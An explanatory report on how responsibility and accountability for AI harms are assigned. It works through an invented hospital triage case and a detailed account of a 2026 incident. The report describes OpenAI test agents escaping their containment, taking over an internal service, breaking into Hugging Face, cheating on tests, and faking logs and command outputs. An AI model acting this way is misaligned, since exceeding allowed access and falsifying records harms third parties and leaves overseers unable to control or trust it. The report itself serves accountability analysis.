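# Attributing responsibility for AI harms and enforcing AI ethics standards

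## What it means to be responsible, accountable or liable

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to an injury, a financial loss or a violation of someone's rights, attributing responsibility means establishing who contributed to the harm, who deserves blame for it, and who has to pay or change something as a result. Enforcing AI ethics standards means getting the organisations that build and use these systems to follow the rules meant to prevent such harms, and acting against them when they do not. Lawyers, philosophers and scholars of public administration worked on the same questions for ships, factories and ministries long before AI. With AI, many organisations usually contribute to one system, and the system can produce an output none of them foresaw. The word "responsible" also causes a good deal of confusion because it has several meanings.

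In an invented case, a hospital installs an AI triage tool in its emergency department. Patients type in their symptoms, a cuff measures their pulse, and the tool ranks them by urgency for a nurse to review. A man of seventy comes in tired and slightly feverish. He has early sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but he also takes a heart medicine that keeps his pulse slow, and the tool's training records included few patients like him. The tool puts him in the lowest category and recommends rest at home. The nurse, who has forty patients on her list, confirms the advice. By morning he is in intensive care. One company had trained the general language model used in the tool, and a smaller firm had adapted it for triage and set the cut-off for sending people home. Hospital managers had dropped a second check by a doctor to shorten the queue.

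### Four kinds of responsibility

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story, reproduced in Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, about a sea captain who got drunk every night and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it, and the courts held him legally responsible for it. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt Hart's senses of responsibility to AI. They take sanity for granted and use four senses: causal, role, moral and legal.

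Being causally responsible for an outcome means being one of its causes. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The firm's cut-off, the missing doctor, the nurse's click, the thin training records, the tool's output and even the heart medicine all pass this test. Passing it does not by itself establish blame. An NHS England document advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues object that nobody will understand how a harm came about without talking about causes.

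Role responsibility is forward-looking and consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The nurse must review the list, and the adapting firm must test its product. Once the man has fallen ill, someone must also warn the other hospitals that use the tool, even if that person did nothing wrong. Porter and colleagues set four conditions for imposing such a duty fairly: it must be clear, suit the context, be something the person can carry out, and not conflict with her other duties. If the hospital told the nurse to review every case carefully and also to clear forty patients an hour, her role fails the last two conditions, and her failure to fulfil it is weak evidence against her.

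A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to blame or praise her for it. As Coeckelbergh recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019), philosophers since Aristotle have usually required that she had enough control over what she did and knew what she was doing. Control comes in degrees. A nurse who can reopen a file and call the patient back has some control, but she would have almost none if her screen closed each file after five seconds.

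The knowledge condition is harder to specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a blameworthy person might need to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives open to her. For consequences, philosophers usually require only that she could reasonably have foreseen them, but they disagree about how specific that foresight must be. Some hold that she must have had in mind the specific kind of event that occurred, while others require only a belief that someone might come to harm. This disagreement matters a lot for AI. The adapting firm surely knew that its cut-off would send some sick people home, since any cut-off would, but it may never have thought of a feverish man on heart medicine. If it didn't, it meets the knowledge condition only on the general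 reading.

Ignorance does not always excuse a person, either. Suppose the tool's manual warned about patients on such medicines, but a hospital manager shelved it without reading it. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", an act that leaves a person ignorant later on, and most philosophers think culpable ignorance is not a full excuse. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that the manager deserves blame for shelving the manual only if he was aware at the time that doing so was wrong. This condition would excuse a great many careless people. Critics respond with cases such as a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food, but still seems blameworthy.

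Coeckelbergh assumes that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, even when it is one of the causes of a harm, and so do Porter and colleagues. Porter and colleagues allow blame for institutions, but only in the sense that it ultimately falls on the people inside them.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or bear a penalty for it. It often follows fault, but legislatures and courts also impose it on parties who did nothing wrong, for instance on an employer for an employee's mistake or on a manufacturer for a defective product. Small changes to the triage case show that all four kinds can occur separately.

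| What happened | A cause of the harm? | Failed in a role? | Blameworthy? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse confirms the advice and has no sign that anything is wrong | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| The nurse sees that the man is grey and confused, and confirms the advice anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the hospital may have to pay as her employer |
| The nurse sees that he is grey and confused and confirms the advice, but a doctor stops him at the door and treats him in time | No, since no harm follows | Yes | Yes, for what she did | No compensation, since there is no injury |
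| The adapting firm tests with all reasonable care and the tool is still defective | Yes | No | No | Yes, where producers are liable without fault |

### Accountability as a relation

A nurse who waves a visibly sick man through may be accountable to a professional tribunal even if a passing doctor saves him and a court has no damages to award. The standard definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. Bovens thought the term had become a label for anything good about government, so he narrowed it to a social relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, meaning a person or body such as a court, a parliament or an inspectorate. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences, even if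 none follow, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information.

Bovens distinguishes five kinds of forum, and the triage case could come before any of them. A health minister might have to answer to parliament (political accountability), the man's family might sue (legal), an inspectorate might investigate the hospital (administrative), and the nurse's professional body might summon her (professional). Patients' groups might also demand a meeting (social), though Bovens doubts that social accountability is always complete, because such groups often lack any power to judge or sanction. The forums apply different criteria and can reach different verdicts on the same case, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

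Suppose the adapting firm publishes a safety report in which the tool agrees with senior nurses on 96 per cent of test patients. The report provides some information about conduct, which an inspectorate could put to good use, but publishing it does not make the firm accountable. The firm chose what to measure and addressed the result to nobody in particular. No reader can make the firm disclose how many of the other 4 per cent had sepsis, and no body has to decide whether 96 per cent is good enough or can withdraw the tool if it is not. Bovens likewise regards open government as a precondition of accountability but not a substitute for it. His definition does, however, allow an actor to take on the obligation voluntarily, as with a voluntary audit (a check of a system or firm against a stated standard), and it includes consequences as informal as bad press. A firm that agreed in advance to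 answer an outside auditor's questions, and to let the auditor publish a verdict, would meet most of that definition.

The man has no guaranteed place in this scheme, since the forum can be a body he has no access to. Coeckelbergh argues that people who use AI to make decisions owe reasons to those affected. On that view, the hospital should be able to tell the man why it sent him home, and the fact that the software ranked him low does not count as a reason.

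### Principles, standards and binding law

A forum needs rules to judge conduct against, and a rule's force depends on where it is written. For example, a rule that a clinician must see every patient before discharge is soft law if it appears in the hospital's AI ethics charter. Soft law consists of principles, codes and pledges that state standards without legal sanctions of their own. Managers who ignore the rule may suffer embarrassment. If a standards body has written the rule into a technical standard, the document will specify who counts as a clinician, what she has to check and how she records it, but following it is normally voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to it. If the rule is in a statute, a public authority can punish the hospital for breaking it.

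Soft law can also be loosely drafted, because nobody expects to litigate over it. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence states that responsibility and liability should "always ultimately be attributable" to people and organisations according to their role in a system's life cycle. Porter and colleagues object to "always". They argue that having a role is necessary for blame, but that a harm can occur without any of the people or organisations involved having done something wrong.

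The main binding law written specifically for AI is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which places extensive legal duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that prioritise patients in emergency departments without diagnosing them, according to the European Commission's guidance page *Essential Services*. The law firm Osborne Clarke says that a system that also counts as a medical device must meet the medical-device rules too. The high-risk duties do not apply yet because they were postponed by amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, summarised in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside other products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

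The delay to the high-risk duties shows how much binding law can depend on technical standards. The standards companies would have used to demonstrate compliance were not ready, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. If a triage tool misranks a patient in December 2026, the patient therefore cannot rely on a breach of those duties, although older law on medical devices and negligence already applies.

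### Who is in the supply chain

Legal duties fall on particular parties, and an AI product involves many. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, searched news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026 for dealings between AI organisations. Starting from 36 model developers, they found about 9,700 organisations. These connections look more like a web than a chain, since one firm often holds several roles and user data flows back to the developers. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, trace who controls and knows what along such a chain and find that no single party has a complete picture. No party in the triage case has one either.

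| Party | Typically controls | Typically knows | Often cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier (sells the patient records) | Which records go in and how staff label them | Where the records come from | What anyone will build with them |
| Model developer (trains the general model) | Design, training, general safeguards | The model's limits and known failures | How hospitals will use it |
| Adapting firm (makes the triage tool) | The cut-off, the testing, the manual | How the tool does on test patients | Flaws that the developer keeps to itself; conditions on the ward |
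| Deployer (the hospital) | Whether to buy the tool, staffing, second checks | Its own patients and routines | Failures at other hospitals |
| Operator (the nurse) | Whether to confirm or override a ranking | What she can observe of the patient | Why the tool ranked him low |
| User (the man at the screen) | What he types | His symptoms and medicines | That his medicine affects the ranking |
| Regulator | Market access, inspections, penalties | What firms report and inspectors find | Daily performance |

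Reed and colleagues give commercial confidentiality as one reason this knowledge is not shared. A party may also be unaware that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several parties' components work together, and so first appear in use. Article 25(4) of the AI Act addresses part of this problem. As CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains, a firm that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information the provider needs.

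The Act calls the developer of a model or a system a "provider", so the term covers both the company that trained the language model and the firm that made the triage tool. The hospital is the "deployer". Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the adapting firm and call the hospital the "user", so the two texts are easy to misread side by side. "Operator" in the Act is an umbrella term for providers, deployers, importers and several others, but it does not include the nurse who uses the tool. The Austrian regulator RTR points out that users and affected persons are not among the Act's actors. A hospital that built its own tool would be both provider and deployer and would have the duties of both.

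The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), this problem begins in machine learning well before a product reaches a hospital, because groups of developers train many versions of a model and pick one using a measure they chose themselves.

A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for blame but no person meets the conditions for being blamed. The triage case would contain one if nobody along the chain had enough control over the man's ranking or could reasonably have foreseen it. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps ever occur.

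## Establishing what happened and who decided what

Blame requires control and foresight, and whether anyone had them is partly a question of fact. After an AI incident, most of the relevant facts are in the files of the organisation that ran the system, so an investigator starts by securing those files. She then builds a timeline, lists the decisions people made at each point (including decisions to do nothing), and notes what each person knew at the time. Throughout, she keeps what the system did separate from the conditions people set for it, because a vivid account of the system's behaviour can easily distract from those conditions.

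The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, is a good case to work through because much of it is public and the gaps are easy to locate. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well AI agents could find and exploit security flaws. An agent carries out a chain of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. The agents left the environment OpenAI had built to contain them, pooled their findings on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems in search of answers to the test.

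### Securing the record

Repairs can destroy evidence. On 5 July, before the break-in, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken over the internal software service that housed the message board. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they took the service offline and preserved its storage. They then rebuilt the service, which cleared the message board as a side effect, according to a shorter account OpenAI published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Without the preserved copy, investigators would probably have lost much of what the agents wrote to one another in May and June. In the hospital case, the adapting firm would destroy evidence if it corrected the cut-off the next morning without keeping a copy of the version in use when the man was sent home.

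The model itself is also evidence. OpenAI moved the saved copies of the main model, known as checkpoints, into restricted storage and barred its researchers from using them. This contains a dangerous model, but it also prevents anyone from rerunning it to find out why it behaved as it did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

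With capable agents, an investigator also has to check whether the system could edit its own records. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents altered some of the logs they could reach and that more than 96 transcripts contained command outputs the agents had faked. The fakes he saw were easy to notice, and he found no case in which agents changed the underlying source of the transcripts. Still, a log is much better evidence if the system could not write to it, and better again if someone else holds a copy. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Those records can confirm what the agents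 did on Hugging Face's side, but not what anyone at OpenAI knew.

### The human decisions

The facts in the first three columns below come from OpenAI's technical report. The last column lists what the company has not publicly explained.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff had noticed | What they did | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | No recorded step to stop it | Whom the team told |
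| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop | Who received this advice and who could have overruled it |
| 5–7 July | A further alert led responders to an administrator-level takeover of an internal service | Took the service offline, blocked the known routes, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July | Who approved the restart, and on what grounds |
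| 10–13 July | No reported alert while agents broke into Hugging Face | No recorded step | Whether anyone was watching the resumed tests more closely than before |
| 19–21 July | Another alert, then stolen credentials that matched Hugging Face's own findings | Stopped the test, told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | How long OpenAI would have needed without Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July |
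| 23–29 July | The models' remaining workloads | Reported a shutdown on 23 July, stopped training and use of the main model on 25 July, shut down one more checkpoint on 29 July | Why the first shutdown missed a copy |

OpenAI has published two chronologies, one in each account. They mostly list what the agents did, and neither has an entry for the advice of 27 June or the restart of 7 July. The body of the technical report gives the advice and the restart one sentence each, and the sentence about the restart uses the word "resumed" for the workloads and doesn't identify who restarted them. That may be natural in a document about security engineering, but an investigator who copied either chronology would miss the two decisions that matter most for responsibility.

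The restart looks like the more serious of the two. By 7 July the staff had confirmed that agents had seized administrator control of an internal service, whereas on 27 June they had only an alert and a plausible explanation for it. But they had closed the routes they knew about before they resumed, and the agents got out again on 8 July through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. Whether resuming was reasonable depends a good deal on what the people who approved it knew about the events of May and June.

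### What each person knew

OpenAI's answer is that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. Taken alone, this seems to excuse them under the knowledge condition for blame. But a team had seen message-board activity in late May, and the responders of 27 June had also identified the message board. At least two groups inside the company therefore had the information before the leaders needed it, so the question is whose job it was to pass it on.

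The company concedes part of this. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Only its shorter account, which uses "should have", admits a failure. OpenAI also promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that these points were unclear in June. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had decided that it had to stop. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

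Investigators know how the story ended, so they can easily credit people with knowledge they did not have. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) published a timeline that is far more useful on human decisions than either of OpenAI's. But in their entry for 27 June, they state that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board. Greenblatt gives that number for 7 to 13 July, on a new board that an agent set up after the rebuild, so the responders in June could not have seen it. Nguyen and colleagues also describe the signs in May as "ignored", but the public record doesn't show whether the team that saw them kept quiet or reported them and got no answer, which would be failures by different people.

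### The dispute over "rogue" agents

OpenAI describes the incident mainly as a case of misalignment, in which the models pursued goals their developers did not intend. The company stresses that agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". It traces the behaviour to tendencies including cheating on tests, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, and adopting goals from other agents. It also reports that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it.

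Nguyen, Meyer, Pickersgill and Kshirsagar object to words such as "rogue" and "autonomous", which they argue suggest a machine with intentions of its own, when people at OpenAI set the goals and the guardrails. Their article accompanies a longer report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, in which they treat the incident as a matter of "AI model hazards", their term for conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. They count 64 days from the first signs on 26 May to the last checkpoint on 29 July, and find a sequence of ordinary operational failures in that period. They worry that investigators who begin by asking why the model behaved as it did will end up building the company's defence.

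Much of the evidence for their reading comes from OpenAI itself. To measure the models' full capabilities, the company had left out safeguards that it uses in its products. Its monitors of the agents' written reasoning did not cover these tests. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, 93 per cent were among those 198. When OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and software that it uses with its models in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That calculation deserves somewhat less weight, because the company improved its monitors after it knew what to look for. Even so, people chose the conditions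 of the original test, and the models behaved very differently under other conditions.

Nguyen and colleagues go too far, though, when they write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled, because OpenAI's repairs of early July held for about two days. The company could have stopped the tests altogether on any of the dates in the table, but it relied on partial controls, which the agents then defeated. The study of model behaviour is also not only a distraction. Without it, nobody would know that training had rewarded cheating, and the firm's choice of training methods is a human decision that belongs on the list. The word "rogue" describes the agents poorly, since some of them refused to take part, and it leaves out the staff.

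California's Attorney General, who has since sued OpenAI, also rejects the "rogue" story. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable. Whether it was depends on how specific the foresight has to be. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the particular flaws the agents used in July, but six weeks earlier staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

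### Who supplied the evidence

Nguyen and colleagues note that nearly everything known about the incident comes from four sources: OpenAI's technical report, a conference talk by OpenAI's security researchers, the METR and Redwood Research report, and a blog post by Hugging Face. OpenAI produced two of these and supplied the data for another.

The METR and Redwood review is independent in some respects. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI did not pay the reviewers for it. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises, and they state that they marked every redaction by the company that was important to their conclusions. But their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and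 almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended, or whether OpenAI had investigated and planned its repairs properly. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

The outside review covers the week of the break-in and the conduct of the agents. It doesn't cover the sighting in May, the alert in June, or the grounds for the restart. The public has only OpenAI's account of who decided what. That account may still be accurate, and several of its admissions are against the company's interest. But no outsider has yet published a check of what it says about those decisions against internal messages or interviews with the staff concerned.

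OpenAI also disclosed the details gradually. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three days after OpenAI's first announcement, neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. That announcement (OpenAI, 2026) did not mention the May sighting or the June alert, which became public in August, but it did say that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the technical report, an alert on 19 July led the team to suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network, but the team connected it with the break-in only on 20 July, when the two companies compared stolen credentials. Hugging Face had gone public four days earlier. California alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. An investigator can sort out these accounts by asking separately when OpenAI noticed that something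 was wrong, when it understood what the agents had done, and who supplied the information it was missing.

### How often outsiders find the failure

Hugging Face could at least see that somebody had broken in. Most publicly known AI failures are also discovered by people outside the organisation that runs the system. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analyses 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, excluding scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. Internal monitoring detected 24 of them, and journalists, users, researchers, regulators and litigants brought the other 456 to light.

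Mumtaz and colleagues then checked the incidents for signs of compliance with several sets of rules, including Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after they reach the market. They rated 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5 per cent) as at least partly compliant with it, against about 24 of the other 456 (5.3 per cent). They call internal monitoring a strong indicator of better compliance and plausibly a direct contributor to it.

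We can learn little from this comparison because the two things it compares overlap. Article 72 requires monitoring, and the study judged compliance by how an incident was detected and by keywords about monitoring. An incident caught by internal monitoring was therefore already more likely to be coded as compliant. The study's statistical test (p < 0.001) makes chance an unlikely explanation, but overlapping measures would give the same result. The study's second comparison also suggests that the overlap inflated the gap. It used the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, and the coding also counted things like recalls, corrections and public disclosure. With these included, the advantage fell from more than sixteen to one to less than two to one (95.8 per cent against 58.1).

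The coding was also crude. A program searched incident reports for words related to monitoring, disclosure, investigation or shutdown, so an organisation's score depended on what journalists happened to mention. OpenAI's technical report uses many such words and would probably score well, even though staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June.

The legal label is misleading as well. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, and the sample goes back to 2020, four years before the Act existed. "Non-compliant" here means that public reports showed no sign of a practice the law would later require of some providers. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that 24 cases is a small sample, that well-run organisations may be better at both monitoring and compliance, and that the database probably misses failures that firms catch and fix quietly. Because of this last limitation, the finding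 that outsiders detected 95 per cent of failures applies only to those that became public. The figure is still useful to an investigator, because it means that the person who raises the alarm will usually have no access to the internal record.

### Duties to report and to keep logs

A reporting duty gives a public authority an early, dated account of an incident, before the company has settled on its story. Existing duties would have covered only part of the Hugging Face incident. The EU's data protection law requires organisations to notify the authority of a breach within 72 hours, but only if it involves personal data. Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. The article covers systems on the market, but the main model in the break-in was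 a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien point out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that no US federal law requires developers to report on their internal models or on incidents involving them.

METR proposes that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder reports that METR has already collected 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results. Such records would have to include near misses. The events of May and June were the best warning anyone had, but they harmed nobody outside OpenAI, so a duty triggered only by injury or damage would not have covered them.

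Logs have a similar gap. Engineers usually design them to record what a system did, and OpenAI's were detailed enough to date some of the agents' actions to the minute. To assign responsibility, an investigator also needs to know who received each alert, what information came with it, what they decided and why. An investigator could answer more of the questions in the table from a one-line entry on 27 June with a name and a reason than from another thousand transcripts.

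### People inside the company

If nobody wrote such an entry, the only remaining evidence is what employees remember and are willing to say. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

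Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. In a joint letter, the three warned that dismissals like theirs were making colleagues afraid to speak.

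OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR includes the sentence "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The memo's author agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

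The public evidence does not settle this. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and the former employees have no written reasons for their dismissal. Nguyen and colleagues treat the dismissals as telling and say the three had raised alarms about internal processes, but that accepts one side's account as established. A developer does have secrets worth protecting, including details of security flaws that others could exploit. The effect on an investigation may be much the same whichever side is right, because two people who knew the internal inquiry well have left the company and those who remain may be less willing to talk to outsiders.

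The case also fits poorly with whistleblower law, which typically protects people who report concerns to an authority. California's Senate Bill 53, as passed in 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to public authorities or to a superior. An outside evaluator working under an agreement with the company is neither, so the law probably would not cover a dispute over how an employee spoke to METR. Both sides would benefit from written terms on what staff may tell an evaluator and, when someone is dismissed, written reasons that an independent body could examine.

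## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

An investigator with a complete record knows who received each alert, what they decided and why, but she still has to work out how much responsibility each person and firm bears. Each of them did part of what led to the harm, and nearly all of them can blame someone or something else. In the triage case, the nurse can blame the tool, the adapting firm can blame the missing doctor, and the hospital can blame the cut-off.

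### Blaming the leader, the group or the individual

The phrase "problem of many hands" comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who was writing about governments. Thompson (1980) argues in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that both usual responses to the problem distort responsibility, and that it is better to assign responsibility to individuals.

The hierarchical response blames whoever stands highest in the chain of authority. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on the article, lists the objection that this person may have had little control over what subordinates did. Leaders also accept this kind of blame rather easily. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) describes a familiar ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility", suffers few consequences, and so cuts short the search for others who were responsible. If OpenAI's chief executive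 had taken full responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, that would not have revealed who advised on 27 June that the run could continue.

The collective response blames the organisation as a whole. This avoids singling people out unfairly, and the organisation usually has the most money for compensation and the most power to reform. But if only the organisation is responsible, Thompson argues, then its members are all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each of them did. A doctor who fought to keep the second check would be judged the same as the manager who dropped it. Even when an organisation takes the blame, individuals bear many of the consequences and have to carry out the reforms.

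Thompson therefore holds a person responsible if her acts or omissions were a cause of the outcome and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. She counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without what she did or failed to do. Thompson calls this test "deliberately weak" in a later book, quoted in Dobel's *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (1988). Many people meet the test, but they are not all equally responsible. Those who protested are less responsible than those who pushed the policy through, and those with more knowledge, access or resources are more responsible than those with less. People also remain responsible for what they did in earlier jobs. Thompson thinks Abe Beame deserved little blame for the steps he had to take as mayor of New York during the city's fiscal crisis, but a good deal for the accounting practices that led to the crisis, because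 he had earlier been the city's controller and budget director.

Dividing responsibility largely means testing people's excuses, and *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines several in detail. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in large organisations, where people are easy to replace. But if it excuses one replaceable person, it excuses all of them, and then nobody is responsible. An investigator can reject an executive's plea of ignorance by showing that mistakes of that kind were probable, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly, without showing that the executive should have foreseen the specific mistake. A manager who asks one nurse to clear forty patients an hour can expect some careless confirmations, even if he could never have predicted this one. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose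 their options, so the investigator has to ask which options were realistically open. The nurse could not shorten the queue, but she may have been able to report that she could not review the list properly.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to name anyone who caused the environmental damage from the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but much easier to identify who omitted the usual precautions when drilling the well.

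Thompson concedes that, after a large disaster, an investigator can blame everyone who deserves it and still find that the harm exceeds the sum of their faults. He then asks who should be responsible for the organisation's design in future. He wants named, independent and well-informed overseers to watch for structural defects and have them corrected, so that somebody will be at fault if this isn't done next time. Investigators still have to find out what individuals did, because nobody can redesign a role without knowing how it failed. Thompson criticises the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to do this and for writing that "information was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it.

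This seems right as far as it goes, and OpenAI's promise to specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart applies it on a small scale. But overseers need real power, because one who can only write memos about a defective release procedure would mainly serve as someone to blame later.

### Four barriers in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computing was eroding accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* takes up the four barriers she described. One is many hands. Another is the habit of treating software errors, or "bugs", as unavoidable, so that nobody has to answer for them. A third is blaming the computer itself, as though it were a moral actor. The fourth is that software companies claim the rights of ownership but use their terms of service to deny responsibility for what the product does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's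 *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that Nissenbaum was concerned with accountability more than liability.

One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Someone could at least find and correct that programming error. Machine learning makes the excuse about bugs harder to answer, because a model can misrank a patient without any line of code being wrong. The tool's makers can describe any particular mistake as part of the normal error rate, but somebody decided what error rate was acceptable and whether to measure it separately for patients on heart medicines.

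According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, professional practice, better management and civil law had considerably lowered the original barriers by 2022, but the systems had changed in the meantime. It is also easier to blame the computer when it writes fluent sentences about its plans, as the dispute over "rogue" agents showed.

### Who counts as a cause

Thompson's but-for test works well in some cases with many contributors and badly in others. Suppose three safeguards could each have saved the man with sepsis. The adapting firm could have added an alert for patients on heart medicines, the hospital could have kept the doctor's check, and the ambulance service could have made its usual follow-up call. None of them did. Each can truthfully say that the other two could have prevented the harm, but its own omission is still a but-for cause, because adding back any one safeguard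 would have saved the man.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a single safeguard would not have prevented the harm. *Being implicated* describes a man trapped under a beam after an earthquake. Three passersby hear him and, unaware of one another, each walks on. It would have taken two of them to lift the beam. If only one had stopped, the man would still have died, so the but-for test clears all three. Yet it seems fitting to be indignant with each of them over his death.

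The test that Porter and colleagues use, which lawyers call NESS (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), handles both cases. If any two of the passersby walk on, at most one rescuer remains, so their omissions, together with the beam and the injury, are sufficient for the death. Each omission is necessary within that set, because without it there would have been two possible rescuers. Every passerby belongs to at least one such set, so all three are causes. Thompson reaches much the same conclusion with an amendment from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, which asks whether an act would have been necessary if no other sufficient act had been present.

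AI systems often produce the second pattern, because many safeguards work only in pairs. For example, an alert helps only if the firm builds it and the hospital gives nurses time to read it. If both safeguards are missing, the firm and the hospital can each correctly say that its own safeguard would have changed nothing. Under the NESS test, neither can use this as a defense.

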